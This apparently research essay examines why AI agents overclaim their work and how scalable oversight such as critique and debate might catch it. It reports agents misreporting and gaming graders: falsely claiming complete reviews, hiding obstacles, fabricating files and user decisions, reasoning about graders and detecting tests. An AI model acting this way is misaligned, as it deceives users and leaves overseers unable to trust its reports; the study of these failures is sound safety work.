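In two of the eight combinations of bonus and task, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the rewarded feature in the first place. A short training run without overclaiming is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to use in a longer one.

### Thinking about the grader

A model may learn to work out what the grader rewards, which is a more general lesson than to praise its own answers. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya published in March 2026, examined part of the RL used to train the company's o3 model, before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more often about how a task might be scored or monitored, even on a task where its reasoning stayed about the same length overall.

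Reasoning about graders increased even though OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in training. Models may therefore learn to think about graders partly because it helps them earn rewards without cheating. However, OpenAI may have missed some cheating.

Later training had uneven effects. On a test in which an agent may falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding job, reasoning about scoring or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs. On a second test, about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI did not know whether the model had stopped thinking about graders on the second test or had only stopped writing those thoughts down. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes the OpenAI researchers as saying they saw similar reasoning increase when models received more capability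 training after safety training.

A model can reason about its grader without changing what it does. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues tested whether such reasoning affected behavior by changing what models from the same o3 run believed about their grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. Both copies then promised a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

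| Point in the RL run | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences. The researchers also taught models about harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later models followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly. Their behavior changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more obedient to everyone in the documents.

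One weakness of the method is that reading the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The increase on style preferences was also weak or uncertain on some individual tests. The researchers studied one RL run and mostly short coding tasks. The models had no safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The experiment still matters for overclaiming because a model that follows its beliefs about the grader could report honestly on work it expects the grader to check and overclaim elsewhere. But Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader supposedly rewarded, not whether it could check the work.

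### From short answers to long tasks

The comparison of pr with b applies to answers of any length. If a grader compares several attempts at a week-long research project and false reports of success score higher on average than honest ones, training will push the agent towards false reports. The experiments on small models support this step of the argument well.

These experiments are a poorer guide to how strongly training would push an agent to overclaim on a long task. In the code experiment, a model that bluffed skipped the search for a bug and gave a false answer. An agent on a long project may work for days, fail, and only then decide what to report. The threshold may therefore apply better to agents that skip work and claim to have done it than to agents that try and fail.

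Honest attempts on long tasks can also get partial credit, whereas a failed counterexample in the code experiment received no reward, however close it came. An agent that finishes eight of a project's ten parts and admits it could not finish the other two may still score well. This would make honesty easier to sustain than the calculation with p = 0.2 suggests.

Developers also cannot get b or p directly from a real grader. Bottman and Oblomkov chose b themselves and had a program that measured p exactly. An LLM judge might reward a confident report heavily on one project and only slightly on the next, and nobody may know how many honest attempts were sound. A lab could estimate both by having experts examine a sample of attempts before training, but the estimates would become outdated as the model changed.

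Scale might also matter. Apart from o3, the models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters and mostly trained on one kind of task for a few hundred steps. Labs train far larger models on many kinds of task and reward honesty in some of those tasks. The o3 results come from a large commercial model, but they show that it became more sensitive to graders, not that graders had rewarded it for false reports.

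## How often deployed agents overclaim, and what that shows

Commercial agents often make false claims about their own work. Published rates run from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers count as a false claim. Even the highest rates do not show that agents learned to overclaim because graders rewarded it, since forgetfulness or a habit of confident writing could produce the same false claims.

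### Reviews that skipped files

In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave agents five review jobs. In the two document jobs, the agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief and vet a collection of mathematical proofs. In the three code jobs, they had to audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The researchers put no pressure on the agents in the prompts and asked them to say how they had scoped their reviews. The tools worked, and the files for each job fitted within every model's context window.

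The researchers tested eight commercial models in their makers' own agent software and four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code jobs. This left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. A single line from a search was enough, as was a line that only a subagent had read, but the file's name alone was not. This rule is generous, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the text. An LLM judge then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of files it had and hadn't touched.

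| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended with a misleading report. An agent could avoid the "misleading" label just by saying it had read selectively.

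The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have read everything in 59.0% of the reviews it left incomplete, and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. Opus 5 ranked as the most honest of the twelve models because Smyth and colleagues counted omissions as well as false statements. If they had counted only false statements, Grok-4.6 would have ranked first.

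### What the false claims hid

The researchers planted one to four defects in each job. Agents missed 58.2% of them in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. Most of the difference seems to come from agents not reading the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

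Runs that admitted their gaps missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. A user who read the report would at least have known to look further, though the reviews themselves were no better.

OverclaimBench does not vary how easily a grader can check the work. In all five jobs, a short program could compare the log with the list of files. Whether the results support the argument about incentives is therefore unclear, because it depends on what graders checked during training. If they usually inspected logs, agents should have learned to be honest about which files they read, and the results count against the argument. If they usually read only the final report, the results fit the argument.

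The rates also come from unusually demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaims.

### Blocked and pressured tasks

Other researchers made the work impossible or gave agents a reason to misreport it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks, each with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file. When the tool for opening files was broken, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate of any model. Kimi-k2 failed to report it in 97.5%. In another set of tasks, the agent could not open the file it needed, but there was a readable file with a similar name next to it. GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without saying so 90% of the time. Some agents invented a document, saved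 it and presented it as the one they were supposed to download.

Agents concealed failures more often when the task required a strict output format, such as a multiple-choice answer. A format with no room for "I could not open the file" makes honesty harder, so some of the concealment may be due as much to the task's format as to the agent.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 tasks, each written in two versions. One version was neutral, and the other differed only by adding pressure (such as a threat of replacement), an incentive, an opportunity to escape checking, or a conflict between goals. The averages below give each model equal weight.

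| Kind of task | Deceptive runs, neutral version | Deceptive runs, with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long workflows | 31.3% | 87.0% |

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates. Its benchmark gives agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and adds pressure, such as an order from an apparent authority or a limit on how often the agent can query a service. Across 477 such tasks, the share of runs that an LLM judge labelled deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding runs without a verdict. In one email task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query limit and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

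One of their examples shows how a grader could reward overclaiming. A user asked the agent to return a cabinet and forward the emailed return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent said so. Another created a text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher task-completion score, so a developer who used that score in RL would have been training agents to fake the label.

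### Real coding sessions

Benchmarks like these select for difficult tasks. Overclaiming is less common in ordinary use, which includes many tasks that agents finish without trouble. The analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions it drew from SWE-chat, a public collection of transcripts.

An overclaim counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. In one severe session, a tool that was supposed to collect a user's decisions returned an empty answer sixteen times. The agent invented the decisions, wrote them into a file for other agents to follow, and presented them as the user's own. In a milder session, an agent listed a navigation link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page. That counted as overselling but not as severe.

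The 1.8% figure probably also misses some cases where an agent skipped a required step, because a judge has to search the whole transcript to notice that the step is missing. A second model argued against every case that the first had called severe, which would have removed some false alarms and perhaps some real cases.

### Why the rates differ so much

The denominator explains part of the difference. In OverclaimBench, 80.4% of incomplete runs had misleading reports, compared with 54.6% of all runs. A sample of real sessions also includes the jobs that agents finished properly. If agents left 10% of real jobs incomplete, gave misleading reports on 80% of those, and a quarter of the misleading reports were severe, then severe overclaims would appear in 2% of all sessions. The low rate in real sessions is therefore compatible with agents usually misleading users when they leave work unfinished.

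Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misbehaviour found across 20,574 coding sessions. Because this is a share of misbehaviour, it doesn't show what share of sessions contained a false report.

The results for two models tested in all three 2026 benchmarks show that the choice of task and the definition of overclaiming also matter.

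| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench: misleading, incomplete reviews only | 59.0% | 94.9% |
| OverclaimBench: misleading, all reviews | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| DECEPEVAL: deceptive, long workflows, neutral | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| DECEPEVAL: deceptive, long workflows, with an inducement | 83.3% | 47.8% |
| AgentDecept: deceptive, tasks under pressure | 0% | 15.0% |

Opus 5 looks far more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol in AgentDecept and far less honest in DECEPEVAL's long workflows. Different definitions may explain some of this reversal. DECEPEVAL counts misleading actions as well as statements, while AgentDecept counts a report that misleads the user if the agent did not later correct it. The tasks and LLM judges also differ. Whatever the reason, a rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to how honestly a model reports on other work.

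A low rate may also mean that the model detected the test. AgentDecept's judge classified only 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's runs as deceptive. But Apollo Research, which tested the model before its release, warned that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, according to the AI news site Transformer. The model too often detected that it was being evaluated. Real sessions avoid this problem, but they mix easy and hard jobs.

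### Obstacles left out of reports

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex.

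The system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) refers to "known obstacles". That wording and the effect of the instructions suggest that the models could have reported the obstacles but did not by default. Guo and colleagues had found that instructions produced only limited reductions, but they tested older models with different prompts.

Omissions can become more common while more serious misconduct declines. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Incentives could explain such a shift. If graders get better at catching false statements but still overlook omissions, an agent can protect its score by saying less. A general preference for shorter reports could have the same effect.

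### Rival explanations

Unlike other explanations, this argument predicts that agents will make more false claims if developers train them on equally difficult tasks but check their work less.

| Explanation | Effect of weaker checking in training, with difficulty fixed | What should change the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graders reward false claims | More false claims | How often graders catch them, and what they pay for admissions |
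| Limited ability | None | The difficulty of the task |
| Lost context | None | The length of the log and the use of subagents |
| Imitation of confident human prose | None | The kind of document the agent is writing |
| Penalties for length | More skipped work, but not more false statements about it | The size of the penalty |

Limited ability explains agents' failures better than it explains their misreporting. When models in OverclaimBench left a review incomplete, more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were about as likely to mislead as less capable ones, though the comparison covered only a few models in each family. Greenblatt's models usually admitted that a job was unfinished when he asked, which also suggests they could tell.

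But an agent may honestly fail to notice a mistake. A good test suite reveals failures to the agent as well as the grader, so agents might make fewer false claims on checkable tasks just because they are better informed, which can mislead researchers about the effect of checkability. This may partly explain why Advani found so few false successes in the telecom tasks, where the user could inspect the system. A fair experiment has to change what the grader sees without changing what the agent sees.

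Lost context is a plausible explanation for overclaiming on long jobs. An agent that has opened dozens of files may lose track of which ones it skipped, especially if its software has shortened the earlier log to save space. Smyth and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this explanation by using files that fitted within the context window, though a model can still overlook information in its context. They also found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which is hard to explain by forgetting. In AgentDecept, longer runs were not consistently more deceptive.

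Subagents provide better evidence that lost context contributes to overclaiming. In 1,200 further runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to subagents. Agents completed more reviews when they had to delegate, but a larger share of the Claude models' incomplete reviews were misleading. A main agent that sees only a subagent's summary may have no information about what the subagent skipped. This cannot explain the GPT models' results, because their incomplete reviews were almost always misleading even when they did all the reading themselves.

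Forgetting should also make agents sometimes fail to mention files they did read. OverclaimBench did not measure this, because it put every run that touched all the files in a single category, whatever the report claimed. Counting these underclaims would be an easy way to test whether forgetting explains the overclaims. If underclaims were much rarer than overclaims, forgetting alone could not be the cause.

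The possibility that models overclaim because they imitate human writing is harder to dismiss. People who write project updates and code reviews usually describe what they did and leave out what they skipped, and a model that learned from such text would tend to do the same. It could even copy the sentence "I reviewed all the files", which is usually true when a person writes it. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, and those models still behaved very differently in OverclaimBench, which suggests that later training matters. The difference might come from RL or from fine-tuning on different examples of finished reports.

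A length penalty could explain why agents stop early. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short tasks led agents to finish too soon even when they had room to continue. A length penalty could also explain omissions, since caveats take up space. OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as using fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, and these models leave out more obstacles. But a length penalty gives an agent no reason to write "I read all 50 files" instead of "I read 30 of the 50 files", since the two are about equally short. In OverclaimBench, explicit false claims were nearly twice as common as omissions.

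Smyth and colleagues also consider an explanation similar to Sam Marks's, that agents call tasks complete because they nearly always completed their tasks in training. If this is right, weaker checking would make little difference as long as the training tasks stayed easy, and overclaims would appear when users assigned longer tasks.

The most direct evidence that incentives affected a deployed model comes from its developer. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI could inspect those graders. But this diagnosis covers one model from 2025, and the same cause may not apply to the twelve models in OverclaimBench.

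### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could use RL to train two copies of one model on the same file reviews. One copy's grader would compare each report with the log, while the other's would see only the report. The tools, any length penalty and the feedback the agents received while working would be the same for both copies.

The researchers would then give both copies new reviews and compare each copy's reports with the logs. Some reviews should contain unreadable files, so that neither copy could finish them. Otherwise, the first copy might learn to read every file and leave too few incomplete reviews to compare.

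Suppose 40% of the original model's reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. If the share fell to 10% in the copy whose grader saw the log and rose to 80% in the copy whose grader didn't, the grader's checking would clearly have caused the difference. If it stayed near 40% in both, the incentive would explain little of the overclaiming. Testing the model before RL would also show how much of the habit it had already learned from imitation.

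To test the other explanations, the researchers could vary the number of files to see the effect of difficulty, or remove the length penalty. They could also give some agents a list of the files they had opened, just before those agents wrote their reports. If most of the false claims then disappeared, lost context would be the more likely cause.

OverclaimBench, DECEPEVAL, AgentDecept and the benchmark by Guo and colleagues all test finished models, so none of them runs this experiment. Smyth and colleagues say their study does not cover the effect of training pressure. The RL experiments on bluffing and self-praise did vary the reward, but they used short answers instead of long agent tasks.

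Of the four benchmarks, DECEPEVAL comes closest to testing the argument, because its "opportunity" condition weakens oversight while leaving the facts and tools unchanged. In one scenario, the system checks only that the attachments are complete and accepts the agent's own account of its review. On tool-use tasks, all nine models deceived more often under this condition than under the neutral one. We would expect this result if agents have learned that unchecked claims are rewarded.

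Xu and colleagues also found that, with an inducement, agents deceived less often in software engineering (37.2%) than in medicine, law or finance (over 70%). They suggest that software tests make false claims easier to expose. But the software figure is almost the same as the average for coding tasks, so the difference may come more from the kind of task than from how easy it is to check. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also went against the pattern, each deceiving in about 65% of coding tasks but only 36% of tool-use tasks when given an inducement.

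Even the opportunity result has more than one explanation. A model might respond to weak oversight because RL rewarded this behavior, or because its training data includes many accounts of people cutting corners when nobody was watching. It might also detect that the scenario is a test. When Xu and colleagues combined inducements on tool-use tasks, Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, while its explicit refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of its transcripts contained safety warnings, which suggests that it was treating the request as suspicious.

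## Scalable oversight as a way to expose false claims

If graders caught more false claims, agents would gain less from making them. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a person or a weaker model judge work they could not evaluate alone. The main methods use other AI models to direct the grader's limited time to the part of the work most likely to be wrong.

Suppose an agent analyses a shop's sales data in 40 steps and reports that a discount raised sales by 12%. At step 23 it counted some orders twice when merging two tables, and without the duplicates the increase disappears. The log contains a warning about duplicate rows, so the report is an overclaim. If each step takes half an hour to check, a full check takes 20 hours. A grader who checks one step at random has a 2.5% chance of picking step 23.

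The later steps may not reveal the mistake, because the agent could have carried out steps 24 to 40 perfectly on the faulty table. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "contamination" for cases like this, in which an agent keeps a wrong result and builds on it.

### Critique

The simplest method adds a second model, the critic, to identify a specific flaw in the analysis. If the reported flaw is that step 23 counts some orders twice, the grader can check that one step in half an hour.

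Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea with summaries of short texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The human writers of some summaries had planted a flaw and tried to hide it. Other people then looked for problems, some with the help of eight critiques written by a model. Those with the critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The critiques did not seem to make people more gullible, since the share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% with help and 73% without).

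An improvement of that size could matter for training. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 for admitting failure, 1 for a false claim that goes undetected, and −1 for one that is detected. If the chance of detection rose from 0.27 to 0.45, the average payoff of a false claim would fall from 0.46 to 0.10, and the agent would do better by admitting failure. But the people in this experiment needed at most about ten minutes per summary, so the result is only weak evidence about work that takes days to check.

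Saunders and colleagues also found that a model could sometimes tell that a summary was bad without being able to say why. They used the model to choose the better of two summaries, either by having it judge directly whether each was flawed or by having it write critiques, whose severity people rated. Direct judgements led to better choices, and their advantage did not shrink in larger models. On some other tasks, such as addition, critiques did better. A critic of the sales analysis might similarly suspect that a 12% increase is too high but fail to trace the error to step 23, leaving the grader with 40 steps to check.

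A critic that can identify a flaw must also convince the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on mathematics problems with known answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic helps a weaker judge. A strong model wrote an answer to a coding or logic problem and argued for it. In one condition, a critic running the same model could agree or disagree with the answer. In the other, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the answer, like a grader who has only an agent's own report. The table shows the change in the judge's score, which weights recognising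 right and wrong answers equally.

| Task | Answering model and critic | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

In the three pairs with large gains, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

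In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. These judges also checked the work much less once a critic was involved, and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues cannot tell whether the critic's advantage or the judge's habit of checking mattered more. For the sales analysis, the second condition means that the grader has to open step 23 and check it, because the critic's report is also unverified until then.

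Critics can sometimes be useful even when they are less capable than the agent. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models improved stronger ones, although the benefit depended heavily on the quality of the critiques.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two equally capable models to debate each other before a judge, who rewards the winner. A debate lets the agent reply to criticism, unlike a single critique, and it can continue until it reaches a claim the judge can check.

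In the sales example, the second model says that step 23 counted orders twice. The agent replies that the repeated rows are separate purchases by the same customers. The second model then points to two rows with the same order number, and the judge looks them up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dispute over a large code change, which ends when the judge checks which version of a library is in use.

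Some debates follow a fixed procedure for narrowing the dispute. The agent claims that steps 1 to 20 and steps 21 to 40 are each sound, and its opponent challenges one half. They repeat this with the challenged half until a single step remains, after at most six divisions in all.

Lying should lose because a false conclusion rests on at least one false claim. The agent can defend that claim only with further claims, at least one of which must also be false. If the opponent challenges the false claim each time, the agent eventually has to defend something the judge can see is wrong. An honest agent with a sound analysis never has to do this. In training, the agent should therefore earn more by reporting the duplicates than by hiding them.

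In theory, a judge can use debate to settle problems far too large for it to solve alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that reading very little of the transcript can be enough for the judge, even on complex tasks. These results assume ideal debaters that can always find the best reply, which real models often cannot.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail if the honest side knows that an argument's conclusion is wrong but cannot find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people, and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments.

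Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factors. The opponent knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false but has no practical way to find out which.

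The sales analysis could go wrong in the same way. Suppose both models can tell that the reported sales exceed the money the shop received, which means there is an error, but neither can find the faulty step. The opponent has to guess which step to challenge. In 39 cases out of 40 it picks a sound step, the agent defends it successfully, and the judge sides with the agent. To the judge, the debate looks the same as one in which an honest agent defends a sound analysis. The chance of detection is again 2.5%, no better than with a random spot check.

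One remedy is to make the agent write out its full argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for the agent to produce, even when its own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate. The first model, the prover, makes the claim and breaks it into parts. The second, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true and does not have to find the flaw.

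1. The prover says whether the main claim is true. The estimator gives a probability that it is true, and the prover earns a small reward that is larger on average the more closely the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the claim than the estimator gave before, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the change and loses if it predicted the opposite.
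4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two models repeat steps 2 and 3 on it, with higher stakes each time.
5. When a subclaim is small enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the person's verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover therefore gains by finding mistakes in the estimator's probabilities, and the estimator limits its losses by giving accurate ones.

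For simplicity, suppose the prover splits the sales analysis directly into its 40 steps. Both models know that one step is wrong, but not which. The estimator gives each step a 97.5% chance of being right. If the prover picks a step at random and claims that this estimate is too low, it gains 0.025 in 39 cases out of 40 and loses 0.975 in the other. Its average gain is 39/40 × 0.025 − 1/40 × 0.975 = 0. In an ordinary debate, the agent would have won 39 times out of 40 because neither model knew which step was wrong.

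Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the protocol. In both, d is the number of levels the prover can break the claim into, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors.

- An honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. This estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, but it does not have to solve the subclaims.

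A prover that is right half the time can thus earn only about half as much reward as one that is always right. Training that finds the prover's best strategy should therefore lead it to answer correctly nearly always. This result holds for average reward, so the judge may still reward a false claim in a particular debate. It also assumes that people judge the final subclaims correctly.

### The stability assumption

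An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if the probability of a wrong answer on each subclaim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit ten of those 40, or a quarter. If each favourable study has a 0.25 chance of being wrong, that can therefore be enough to change the conclusion, which gives ρ = 4.

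The sales analysis is much less stable, because one wrong step is enough to ruin it. If each of 40 steps has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the errors could be arranged so that exactly one always occurs, which would make the conclusion certain to be wrong. This gives ρ = 40. An estimator could exploit this against an honest agent by giving each step a 97.5% probability of being correct while saying that the whole analysis is certainly wrong. It would be off by only 0.025 on each step, so the agent would earn very little by exposing the estimator's error.

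Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that developers would need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. An ordinary debate with q subclaims at each level and an opponent that challenges them at random would need q^d. When every part of an argument has to be right, ρ equals q, so the new protocol needs as many debates as the ordinary one. It helps most when an argument rests on many pieces of evidence and would still hold without a few of them. An agent could make its conclusion about the discount more stable by reaching it independently from till records, bank deposits and stock counts.

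If an honest agent cannot find a stable argument, the protocol may reject a true conclusion, but it does not reward false ones. This is safer than accepting false claims, although agents trained this way might learn to avoid delicate but correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in how the first version of the theorem defined stability.

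In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to try training models with this protocol, using questions about long texts, but the training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. The prover also wrote subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

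Guan and Hou's claim that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale seems too strong, because their main models had 1 billion parameters, they tested nothing larger than 8 billion, and they list model size as a limitation. They also say the results do not refute the theory. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

### Splitting work into checkable parts

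Debate breaks work into parts to find one disputed step, but a grader can also check every part. Some developers train a separate model to score every step of a solution. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that this works well in mathematics when each step has a local answer to check, but that open-ended agent work often has no such answers.

Checking work in stages can stop errors from spreading. If a person reviewed the sales analysis after every ten steps, they could find the duplicate orders at step 30, before the agent based its last ten steps on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. In training, though, few developers could afford to pay a person to review every attempt four times.

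False alarms also add up over a long analysis. If an automatic checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a sound 40-step analysis passes every check only about 45% of the time (0.98^40). A grader that required a perfect record would reject most of the honest work of this length. One that allowed one or two failed checks could accept the analysis with the error at step 23.

Splitting the work may even make it worse. Kenton and colleagues told a model to write its solutions in short numbered steps for the judge. The model's accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

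Work is harder to check when its quality depends on the whole rather than on each step. All 40 steps of a sales analysis could be correct, but the analysis could still credit a discount for a December rise in sales that would have happened anyway. The mistake is in the choice of comparison. Similarly, a strategy memo can have accurate figures and sensible paragraphs but recommend a bad strategy. A critic can still point out that the comparison with December is unfair, so critique does not depend on dividing the work into steps. But the grader then has to judge the whole argument, and checking one narrow fact may not settle whether the critic is right.

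Splitting a question into smaller ones can also be circular. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. Judging an answer may require answering complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Before 2025, experiments on debate gave mixed results. Many used questions about a story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. In the first of these experiments, in 2022, short debates between people did not help judges, but later experiments found that debate helped judges more than consultancy did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win such debates. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, reports that as the debaters got better, the judge's accuracy rose significantly under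 debate but not under consultancy. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, the gains were smaller or absent.

Elasky and colleagues take this to suggest that debate had worked partly by finding relevant passages for the judge. That might be enough for agent work. A grader with half an hour to check a 20-hour log is in much the same position as a judge who cannot read the story, and would benefit from a debater that points to the warning about duplicate rows.

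*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that tested people on unfamiliar scientific subjects without hiding any source from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about subjects such as supersonic aircraft, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Judges chose between the two claims before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject.

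| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI arguing for one claim | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The two AI results come from runs in which the researchers did not give the judge a starting belief. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. Debate did not produce a comparable gain in most of the other settings with AI judges.

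Debate helped people, while hearing from a single advocate did not. This supports adding an opponent when a grader would otherwise see only the agent's report. But 57.6% accuracy is still poor, since guessing between two options would be right half the time. A grader with that accuracy would accept many false claims. GPT-5.2 was right more often before reading any debate than people were afterwards, which left it less room to improve.

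Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. When similar judges discussed a case, those in an initially correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The reverse happened when the judges were more varied.

### Training against a critic

These experiments measured whether debate helps a judge, but the argument about overclaiming depends on what happens when a model trains for many steps against that judge.

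Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

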